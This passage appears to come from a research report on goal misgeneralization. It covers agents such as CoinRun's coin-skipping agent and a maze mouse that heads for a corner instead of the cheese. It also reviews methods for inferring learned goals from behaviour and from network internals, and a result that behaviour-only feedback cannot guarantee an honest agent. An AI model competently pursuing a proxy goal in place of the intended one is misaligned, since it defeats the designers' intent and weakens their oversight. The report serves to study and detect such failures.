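The ACE experiment comes closest to the retraining test. After only 100,000 further steps, its agent collected clearly more coins than the standard agent. Langosco and colleagues' training run took 200 million steps, so this quick improvement suggests that the agent already had most of the capability it needed. However, the experiment did not include an untrained network given the same 100,000 steps, and the definition requires that comparison.

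Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because brief retraining can teach an agent both to recognize the coin and to pursue it. A cleaner test would train the network only to report where the coin is, as the sphere-following agent was trained to report its partner's position, and give no reward for collecting the coin. If the agent then began to collect relocated coins, poor perception would have been the main obstacle. If it could report the coin's position and still ran past it, a wrong goal would be the better explanation, provided that the part of the network that chooses moves could use the new information.

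The existing evidence on probing is indirect. Langosco and colleagues' agent collected visible coins more often than it would have hit invisible ones, so something in the network must have responded to the coin. Yet the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates of future reward across 950 images. A network can detect an object without this affecting a particular output, and later researchers found channels that track the cheese inside a maze-solving network. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's score hardly changed, which is consistent either with the agent failing to detect visible coins or with it detecting them but not pursuing them.

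A choice between objects can separate some explanations that a single object cannot. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, trained to reach a yellow line, went to a yellow gem instead of a red line. It could evidently detect the gem, but it may have been pursuing anything yellow or failing to distinguish the gem from the yellow line. Offering it a yellow gem and a yellow line would help. If it reliably chose the line, it could tell them apart and had taken the gem only as second best. If it chose each half the time, the result would fit both explanations, and only examining the inside of the network could separate them.

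*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) studies AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, and it treats "goal formation" as one of four capabilities. A model fails at this when it turns its instructions into the wrong local target, such as a simpler proxy. This classification is convenient for developers deciding what to train next. But it makes every goal failure a kind of capability failure, so it no longer distinguishes an agent that gets stuck from one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

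Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, accepts the distinction between goal and capability failures as a description of behaviour but finds the two hard to separate inside an agent that plans. Zhao's agents propose target states to themselves, including some they could never reach, and Zhao adds a component that learns to reject the unreachable ones. Judging a target requires understanding whether and how the agent could reach it, which is a matter of capability. An agent that judges targets better also chooses fewer wrong ones, so the same improvement reduces both kinds of failure.

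### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of testing an agent's behaviour can separate its goals from its competence without further assumptions. They were writing about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any policy.

They describe an agent by two things, a reward function R that captures what it wants and a planner p that turns wants into actions. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, along with its biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy:

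p(R) = π.

The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal. In CoinRun, for example:

- wants the wall + always makes the best moves → runs to the wall
- wants the coin + always takes the wall for the coin → runs to the wall

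The first line describes goal misgeneralization and the second a capability failure, and both predict the same moves in every level. Running more levels cannot distinguish them, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. By contrast, more observation can help with the more familiar problem that several rewards can fit one behaviour. Amin and Singh showed that watching an agent in a few well-chosen environments removes much of that ambiguity, but only if the agent acts optimally.

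Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't, in general, rule out explanations that seem contrived, like the second line. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Among the simplest pairs are absurd ones, such as an agent with no goal and a planner that just produces its actual behaviour. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to the program's length. The result is an agent whose goal is to avoid the wall but whose planner always picks the worst moves for doing so.

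These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible description of a human is much more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases are intricate. That argument may not carry over to a CoinRun agent, whose sensible description could be short. The reversed description would be about as short, so we could not use simplicity to choose between them.

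### What further assumptions can do

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope a few simple ones will be enough.

The agents-and-devices calculation already includes an assumption about competence. Its agents choose the best move with some fixed probability and otherwise err at random. This excludes an agent that wants the coin but systematically mistakes the wall for it, so the calculation cannot identify such an agent. The restriction is sensible, but the paths themselves don't show that it holds.

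*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economic methods for inferring preferences with those from machine learning. Real choices look partly random to an observer. Economists commonly explain this by supposing that the chooser knows something the observer doesn't, so the chooser can still be perfectly rational. The agent model above would treat the same unexpected choice as a mistake, so how competent the chooser looks depends on which model the observer starts with.

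A person's bias can help an observer infer what the person wants, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person walks away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows where it is. An observer who didn't know about the optimism could draw the wrong conclusion. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that every method for inferring rewards from behaviour needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and that no simple model can be fully right for humans. They work out how much uncertainty about the reward remains under the most common models.

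Another approach is to learn the planner too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such method as promising. It starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases. The method relies on an assumption about the agent, because its starting point favours explanations in which the agent is mostly competent.

One can also look at how the agent works. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but the program Alice follows would show which one she has. If she wants money, the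 program estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are high. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates them from his behaviour and calls when they are low. But this works only if the variable labelled "probability of winning" really stands for that, and the variables in a neural network are not labelled.

The experimenters in CoinRun know how the agent was trained and can retrain it, so they are in a better position than someone watching a stranger. The theorem does not cover what they learn that way. Whether the failure is one of goal or capability also matters in practice. Both descriptions fit the agent's current policy, but an agent that wants the coin and mistakes the wall for it should do better once its vision improves, whereas an agent that wants the wall should not.

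### A decision procedure

The definitions and tests can be combined into a procedure for a new experiment:

1. Before the test, write down the intended goal, the reward it implies in the test levels, and at least one non-trivial rival goal.
2. Run the agent on new levels where the two goals call for the same behaviour. If it does badly there, the problem is one of capability.
3. Run it on distinguishing levels. If its return is close to the best that any policy could achieve under the intended goal, there is no failure to classify.
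4. Score the same episodes under the rival goal, and compare the result with a random policy and a simple reactive rule. If the agent does no better than the random policy, record a capability failure. If it does no better than the reactive rule, the behaviour may not call for a goal at all.
5. If the agent clearly beats both, find out whether it could do the intended task, through brief retraining, probing and a cost-free choice. If it could, it meets the definitions of both Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues. If it could not, the former still count it as goal misgeneralization and the latter count it as a capability failure.

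The grid-world experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* include the main checks from steps 2 and 4. Step 5 matters less in the cheese games, where the network received the cheese's position on a separate grid.

A single episode can contain both failures, for example when an agent runs past the coin and then dies before the end. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which studies agents that navigate by following spoken or written directions, traces a failed run to the earliest error that caused the failure, since many errors do no harm. By that rule, the agent that ran past a reachable coin failed before it died. The method assigns every failure to some capability, so an experimenter would have to add "wrong goal" to the list of possible causes.

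Some cases stay undecided after all five steps. "Quickly" has no agreed threshold, so an agent that learns to collect coins in half the time an untrained network needs could count as either a goal failure or a capability failure. The Monster Gridworld agents that ended up between the intended goal and the proxy fit neither description. An experimenter can describe an intermediate goal that fits them well, but only after seeing what they did.

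Step 4 can also give a wrong answer, because it tests only the rival goals that someone thought to list. An agent that skilfully pursues an unlisted goal will look incapable. And when an agent really is incapable, its behaviour reveals little about its goal. The sphere-following agent with the flipped view may still have been trying to reach its partner, moving upward each time because its view showed the partner in the wrong place. If someone corrected its vision, it would follow an anti-expert as closely as before.

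## Inferring the learned goal from behaviour

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin could have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. A tall wall closes every level on the right, so both goals produce the same moves wherever the coin is. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by making the wall permeable. An agent with the goal of reaching the wall should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. In all 114 cases where their agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

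With no exceptions in 114 cases, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3%, so we can reject the idea that the agent wanted to stay at the wall. The agent may have been trying to move right, but it may also have been trying to get as far as possible from its starting point, or even to touch the wall once. In training, the episode ended when the agent took the coin beside the wall, so training never shaped what it did after arriving. An agent whose goal was to touch the wall once would have no goal left after touching it, and could keep running. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives could explain the agent's behaviour, and say it is enough for their purposes that a plausible proxy exists.

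More tests could rule out some of the possible goals. If the character started in the middle of a level, with open ground on both sides, an agent whose only goal was to leave its starting point would sometimes go left. But some rival goals would still fit the agent's behaviour in every test of this sort.

### Why tests never leave exactly one goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It is usually assumed that the agent acts optimally, which excludes explanations based on systematic mistakes. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour even under this assumption. It calls the ambiguity "experimental" if observing the agent in another environment could remove it, and "representational" if no environment could.

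| Rival to "move right" | Why it fits the CoinRun agent | Could a new level rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the reward for moving right | It is the same goal in different units | No |
| The same reward for everything | Every behaviour is optimal | No |
| A reward for whatever the agent does | The agent's own behaviour is optimal by construction | No |
| Get far from the starting point | It calls for the same moves in every level tried | Yes |

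Amin and Singh consider the rescaled reward harmless. They prove that multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which policies are optimal, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. But their agents act forever, and adding a constant can matter when the agent's choices affect how long an episode lasts. In Brown and Young's maze, adding 0.2 to every reward would turn the penalty of 0.1 per step into a gain of 0.1, and the agent would do best to avoid the cross and collect the gain for all 200 steps.

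A constant reward is also consistent with the behaviour in every experiment, so Amin and Singh require a method to find the right reward only for agents that have preferences.

A reward function can give 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. It is useless as an explanation of the agent's behaviour because it only restates the policy. Amin and Singh exclude it by letting rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches. Langosco and colleagues let rewards depend on the action as well, so their definition permits it unless the observer leaves it off the list of candidate goals.

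To illustrate experimental ambiguity, Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, less than x and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The agent's behaviour in a second maze shows that it values y. In a third, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If the agent stays where it arrives and its discount factor is, say, 0.8, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 means that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

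An experimenter who could build any environment on a fixed set of d states could measure the whole reward function in this way:

1. Place the agent in one of two states and let it stay or switch. Its choice shows which state it values more. Many pairs fit into one environment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The worst state can be found in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
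3. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will accept. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough.

This result is of limited help for a trained network because it assumes the agent acts optimally in every environment, however strange. A CoinRun agent has never encountered a move that teleports it to the best state 70% of the time. If it chose badly when offered that move, we could not tell whether its learned goal gave that state a low value or it had not learned what the move does.

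Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only rearrange the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. After one maze, even the best of the standard methods was off by more than 5 on some square. After 25 mazes, the largest error was about 0.27 when the experimenter chose each new maze to eliminate as many remaining reward functions as possible, and about 0.97 when the mazes were chosen at random. A few well-chosen test levels can therefore reveal more about a goal than many random ones, at least when the agent is competent in all of them.

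Langosco and colleagues see goal misgeneralization as a possible result of experimental ambiguity, which arises when the test levels distinguish the agent's behavioural objective from the intended goal but the training levels do not. An observer trying to identify the behavioural objective faces the same ambiguity, because the agent's behaviour on the test levels is also consistent with more than one objective.

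### What still follows from behaviour

Predicting an agent's choices may not require knowing its exact goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can predict in a new environment. They assume that the agent takes the best action according to its model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of each action in the training environment. An agent is "weakly predictable" in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one of its options, and "strongly predictable" if only one option remains.

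Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. The AI then treats patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a value that only 40% of the training patients had. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that fit the training data equally well:

| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
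|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with one of these models would choose B for the new patients, and an AI with the other would choose A. The AI's earlier behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

Among the 40% of training patients who already had the relevant blood pressure, B always worked and A worked for half. This gives B a lead of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, as a share of all patients. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure. The AI could believe that only A would help them, or that only B would, so its estimate of B's lead could be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because this range includes both positive and negative values, an observer can't rule out either treatment.

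In this simple setting, an observer can rule out an option only if another option's lead in familiar cases is larger than the share of unfamiliar cases. Every CoinRun training level had the coin at the end, so 100% of levels with a relocated coin were unfamiliar. No lead can exceed that, so the agent's behaviour in training could not rule out anything it might do with a relocated coin.

Watching an agent that is competent in several environments narrows down the goals it may have learned. However, if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any goal.

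All of this assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize, but in goal misgeneralization that goal is in doubt. Bellot and colleagues therefore also consider a medical AI that pursues its own notion of health instead of the recorded one. Suppose the AI's notion agrees at least 90% of the time when the record shows a healthy patient. The lowest possible lead for B over A then falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and the lowest possible lead for A over B falls from −0.8 to −0.82. If nothing links the two notions, both figures fall to −1, as if the observer had no data.

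Good performance in training provides some link between an agent's goal and the reward, because an agent that scores well must be pursuing something related to the reward. But this link holds only in the training environment. Even if the AI's notion agreed with every healthy record, the formula would still give −0.6 and −0.8, and the observer couldn't rule out either treatment.

Training that relies on behaviour has a similar limit. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no training strategy with feedback based only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

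### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

An observer who can't identify an agent's one true goal can still measure how well a given goal predicts the agent's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines such a measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Like the agents-and-devices calculation, it builds on Dennett's idea, but it measures a degree of goal-directedness instead of choosing between two descriptions.

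Their term for what an agent may be maximizing is a utility function, which plays the same role here as a reward function. For a known utility function U, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each average score that a policy could achieve under U, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success.
2. Among these policies, choose the one that best predicts the agent's actual moves.
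3. Measure how much better it predicts them than random guessing does.

In symbols, if π is the agent's policy, q is one of the policies from step 1 and n is the number of available actions, the score is

MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(action) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where the sum covers all the agent's decisions and E is the average over what the agent actually does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and makes a single move. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor gives that move a probability of 0.8. The predictor's average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

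| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score for the goal "get the cheese" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is just as predictable from the cheese as one that always runs towards it, so the last row is correct even though it may look wrong. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this can put a minus sign on the scores of agents that do worse than random.

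The measure handles two of the rivals that no test level can eliminate well. Doubling every reward leaves the score unchanged, and a constant reward always scores zero because the most random policy for it is random guessing. The reward for "whatever the agent does" remains a problem because any policy that never randomizes gets the maximum score for it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing utility functions that depend on outcomes and not on the agent's own actions. Another option is to penalize complicated utility functions.

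If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the method searches a family of them and reports the highest score. For the mouse, a family based only on whether it gets the cheese contains three distinct goals: getting the cheese, avoiding it and not caring. In larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the search adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. This search may miss the best function, so its result is a lower bound on the highest score.

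The highest-scoring goal need not be the one the designers rewarded. MacDermott and colleagues show this in a 4-by-10 grid where an agent walks from the top left corner to the top right, with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. They enlarged the rewarded area from one square to as many as four and calculated the best policy each time. As the area grew, the score for the true reward fell, because more policies did well by it and doing well was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The highest score found by searching over possible goals stayed high. The best policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted the agent's behaviour better than the true reward did.

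A high score also can't show that an agent wants something for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an earlier state, it scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. For example, a mouse that can get the cheese only by standing on a particular square will score at least as high for standing there as for eating the cheese.

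For CoinRun, one could compare the scores for "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level". On the training levels the two would be about equal, since both goals predict the same moves. On the test levels the score for "reach the end of the level" should be clearly higher. The comparison would still depend on which levels the experimenter used, because the score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the agent encounters. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be the ones that keep predicting well when the situation changes, but they leave this to future work. They also acknowledge that the calculation may be intractable in large environments. A low score may only mean that nobody measured what the agent cares about.

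### Testing preferences without an intended goal

The methods above can compare a learned goal with an intended one. Brown and Young's experiment with pairs of objects does not need an intended goal.

The training goals were 12 objects: crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings, each in black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained them further, one copy on each of the eight red and black objects. They left out blue second goals because the network receives red and blue in the same way, each through one colour channel. The main analysis used the 12 single-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, 108 in total. Brown and Young trained another 190 agents with an extra object in the maze that did not affect the reward, bringing the total to 298.

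For the tests, Brown and Young added green objects and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 pairs of objects, or 27,600 in all. In each episode, it could reach either object first or run out of time.

The chess-style ratings that summarize the results are Elo scores. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

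1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An object that leads another by 100 points has a 64% chance of being chosen over it, and one that leads by 400 points has a 91% chance. Brown and Young also treated "reaching nothing" as an option with a score of zero, so an agent usually goes to an object with a positive score if no other object is available. Most objects had negative scores, so a typical agent ignored most of the objects it was shown.

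Scores of this kind can describe an agent only if its choices are reasonably consistent. If an agent preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, no set of scores would fit. The scores correctly predicted the agents' choices in about 90% of the held-back pairs, excluding near-ties. This is strong evidence that the agents had stable preferences among objects, including objects they had never seen in training.

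### What earlier training leaves behind

To measure the agents' preferences for each feature, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared it. The agent trained on a red cross had a much stronger preference for crosses than for red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond went mainly for red objects. The mazes and network were the same, so whether red became the main goal or a minor one depended on the shape paired with it.

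Agents trained on black objects relied on shape. The maze walls are also black, which may make colour a poor cue for finding the objects.

An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for reaching either. To check that the first stage was responsible, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal. The agents trained on that feature preferred it much more strongly than the others did.

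When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier preference also interfered with learning a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less, and red more, than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent that already pursues red objects can succeed in the second stage without learning anything about crosses. The training curves support this explanation, since some agents' reward did not drop when the goal changed to an object with a feature they already pursued.

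The order of training mattered when the goals shared a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second in training. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

These results add to the inductive-bias explanation of goal misgeneralization. A second stage of training on red crosses is underspecified, because "go to red things" and "go to crosses" both earn the reward. The agent's earlier training helps determine which of these goals it learns.

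### Predicting preferences from training history

In Brown and Young's model of this process, 55 of the 57 parameters form the saliency matrix, which controls how quickly simulated training raises the value of each feature and how much of that gain spills over to other features. The other two parameters are τ, which controls how reliably a trained agent is expected to reach its goal, and a common starting level for the learned values.

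The simulated training raises the goal object's total value v until

v = 1/τ

and then stops. With the fitted τ of 0.698, training stops at a value of 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal. If earlier training has already brought the object close to that value, there is little left to learn. The model uses this to explain why old preferences can block new ones.

The table shows the effect using Brown and Young's fitted numbers. It lists the values that the model's formula gives for two training histories that both end with the red cross. The number in brackets is the predicted chance that the agent reaches the object when it is the only one in the maze.

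| Object | Trained on the red cross only | Trained on the red diamond, then the red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 (81%) | 1.43 (81%) |
| Blue cross | 0.57 (64%) | −0.79 (31%) |
| Red diamond | −0.94 (28%) | 1.86 (87%) |

Both agents should perform equally well on the task they were last trained on. Outside that task, the two-stage agent should usually go to a red diamond and ignore a blue cross, while the other agent should do the reverse. The two-stage agent should even prefer the red diamond to the red cross it was most recently trained to reach, because the second stage strengthened its preference for red.

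Spillover between features can raise or lower a value. Training on diamonds raises the value of circles, for example, while training on crosses lowers the value of rings. Brown and Young compared the full model with simpler versions, using a loss that would be zero for perfect predictions:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Treat all three outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Use only the last training stage | 0.204 |
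| Allow no spillover between features | 0.177 |
| Ignore the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Fit a value for each feature directly to each agent's choices | 0.125 |
| Fit a value for each object directly to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

The last two rows show the best that any model could do by assigning values to features or to objects. They are not predictions, because they use the choices that the model has to predict. The full model gets most of the way from an uninformed baseline to the best result possible with feature values. The gap between the last two rows shows that an object's value is not simply the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

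The full model correctly identified which of two objects an agent preferred in 88% of clear cases. Accuracy fell to 79% when Brown and Young left out the episodes where the agent reached neither object, so part of the model's success comes from predicting when agents will ignore an object.

### What the method gains and what it drops

Experiments like CoinRun test whether an agent does one particular thing its designers wanted. Brown and Young's method describes the agent more fully by giving every object a score, and their model can estimate those scores before anyone tests the agent. The method can also describe agents that fall between two goals, which were awkward to classify in Monster Gridworld. It doesn't require anyone to decide what the agent should do with a particular object, such as a green circle.

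A result can count as a mistake only once someone has decided which goal was intended. The agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still goes to blue diamonds. Its training failed if the developers meant the second stage to replace the first goal, but worked if they meant it to add a goal. The agent's scores are the same in both cases. Brown and Young therefore call their subject "goal generalisation" and treat goal misgeneralization as one instance of it.

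The method also doesn't separate an agent's goal from its competence. An agent may pass by a black ring because it doesn't want it or because it can't easily see it against the black walls, and the score is low either way.

Finally, the experimenters still have to choose which possible goals to consider. Brown and Young's list consists of 24 objects described by colour and shape, and an agent whose goal is not on the list can appear to have hardly any goal. A mouse that always ran to the top right corner would usually reach neither object in a pair, and would hit one only if it happened to be on the way, so all 24 objects would get similar, low scores. An agent that always went to the nearest object would also appear indifferent. The objects' positions are random and the scores average over them, so it would choose each member of a pair about half the time. In both cases the scores would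 correctly show that the agent has no favourite object, but they would not reveal the simple rule that predicts almost every move it makes.

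## Looking for the goal inside the network

Looking inside the network of a mouse that always runs to the corner might reveal what Brown and Young's scores would miss. Several groups have tried this with game-playing agents by studying activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. A network can hold information it never uses, so finding activations that match the position of a coin or a piece of cheese proves little. Researchers therefore usually also change the activations and check whether the agent behaves differently.

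### What the critic valued in CoinRun

The CoinRun network has two outputs: an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. After training, the agent needs only the actor.

Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates for 950 images depended on the stage of the level, not on the coin. The average estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else. They also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

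In a typical episode with the permeable end wall, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the agent ran through the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value being at the wall and the actor had learned to move right, even though the actor and critic share most of their network. Because the actor learns from the critic, they call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". An actor could therefore learn a wrong goal even from a critic that values the right thing.

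However, the critic's output is a prediction, and calling it a goal takes a further inference. In every training level, an agent at the wall was about to receive 10 points, so a high estimate there was correct. Training never covered the area beyond the wall, so the critic's lower estimates there may only reflect that gap. Langosco and colleagues changed the images and the level but not the network's activations, so their study shows what the estimates depend on but not how the network computes them.

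Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for signs that a CoinRun agent registers the coin. They paired the agent with an expert trained on randomly placed coins, and trained a controller to choose which of the two should act at each step. A controller given the game's image chose the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A second controller, given only the activations in the agent's next-to-last layer, chose the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to choose it near ledges.

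Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The second controller performed very well by asking for help at ledges, where many of the coins were, so detecting the coin from the activations may have added little. Earlier layers could also represent the coin without passing that information on. A more direct test would be to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the coin's position from the activations.

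### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The most detailed study of a misgeneralizing agent concerns the corner maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. The network was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right, then tested on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

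Mini and colleagues first looked at mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They excluded mazes with the cheese in the training region, leaving 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of these. In the others, it usually went towards the corner, though it sometimes reached neither.

A convolutional layer produces channels, which are grids of numbers that roughly keep the layout of the picture. About halfway through this network there are 128 channels, each 16 by 16, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, inspected the channels by eye, and found 11 in which the high values followed the cheese.

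To test whether the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, they ran it on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore seem to carry mainly the cheese's position, along with some other information.

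A comparison with 11 other channels chosen at random gave weaker support. The table shows how much the replacement changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves, averaged over the squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Changing the cheese's position made a difference only in the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But most of those channels' effect occurred even when the cheese stayed in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would be if the channels carried only the cheese's position, and that an average can hide large changes at a few squares. This matters in a maze, where most squares offer only one sensible move and where the mouse ends up depends on its choices at junctions.

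### Redirecting the mouse

In the most striking test, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation. They chose a square in the maze, found the corresponding position in channel 55, one of the 11, and set the activation there to +5.5. The mouse often went towards the chosen square and ignored the real cheese.

The edits gave only partial control over the mouse. For each square, the researchers calculated the geometric mean of the probability, at each step, that the mouse would take the direct route there. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. A mouse choosing among its five actions at random would score 0.2. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target, although the edits helped at every distance. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so other parts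 of the network must track the cheese too.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without the cheese and took the difference, which they call the cheese vector. Subtracting it in the same maze made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it had no effect. They built a similar vector for the corner by extending the maze so that a path reached farther into the top right. Adding that vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

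These experiments show that the network uses the cheese's position to choose its moves, but they don't quite show that the researchers changed the mouse's goal. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and editing channel 55 was much like showing the mouse cheese somewhere else. Both could redirect the mouse without changing its goal, just as moving a dog's bowl redirects the dog without changing its appetite. The goal, if there is one, lies at least partly in how the later layers turn the cheese's position into moves towards the cheese, and Mini and colleagues did not trace that part of the network.

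### Ignoring cheese that the network has located

The 11 channels track the cheese's position even in the many mazes where the mouse passes up the cheese. For this network, that largely rules out the explanation that the mouse ignores distant cheese because it cannot detect it. The position is available halfway through the network, but the later layers do not always use it. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this favours a goal failure over a capability failure, since the mouse can evidently find the cheese and walk to it.

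We can't assume the same is true of the other agents in this report. The cheese in this network's training mazes moved around within a small region, so locating it was useful. The network's convolutional layers could then detect cheese outside that region too. In the original demonstration, the mouse trained with the cheese always on the same square. Mini and colleagues note that the networks trained on the two smallest regions, one square and 2 by 2, did not pursue cheese outside the top right corner, and excluded these networks from their comparisons. The CoinRun agent's coin never moved in training either, and Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that the agent's network may hardly represent the coin.

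### One goal or several

Mini and colleagues describe the mouse as having several goals and pursuing one or another depending on the maze. Part of their evidence is that the layout predicts which way it will go. They fitted a statistical model with three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. The model predicted the mouse's choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

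When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, the mouse was no longer drawn to the cheese and was drawn more strongly to the corner. This is further evidence that the network handles the two attractions at least partly separately.

But the same behaviour fits a single goal that gives value to both the cheese and the corner. An agent with that goal and a discount factor below 1 would head for whichever was worth more after discounting for distance, much like Amin and Singh's agent with two valued squares.

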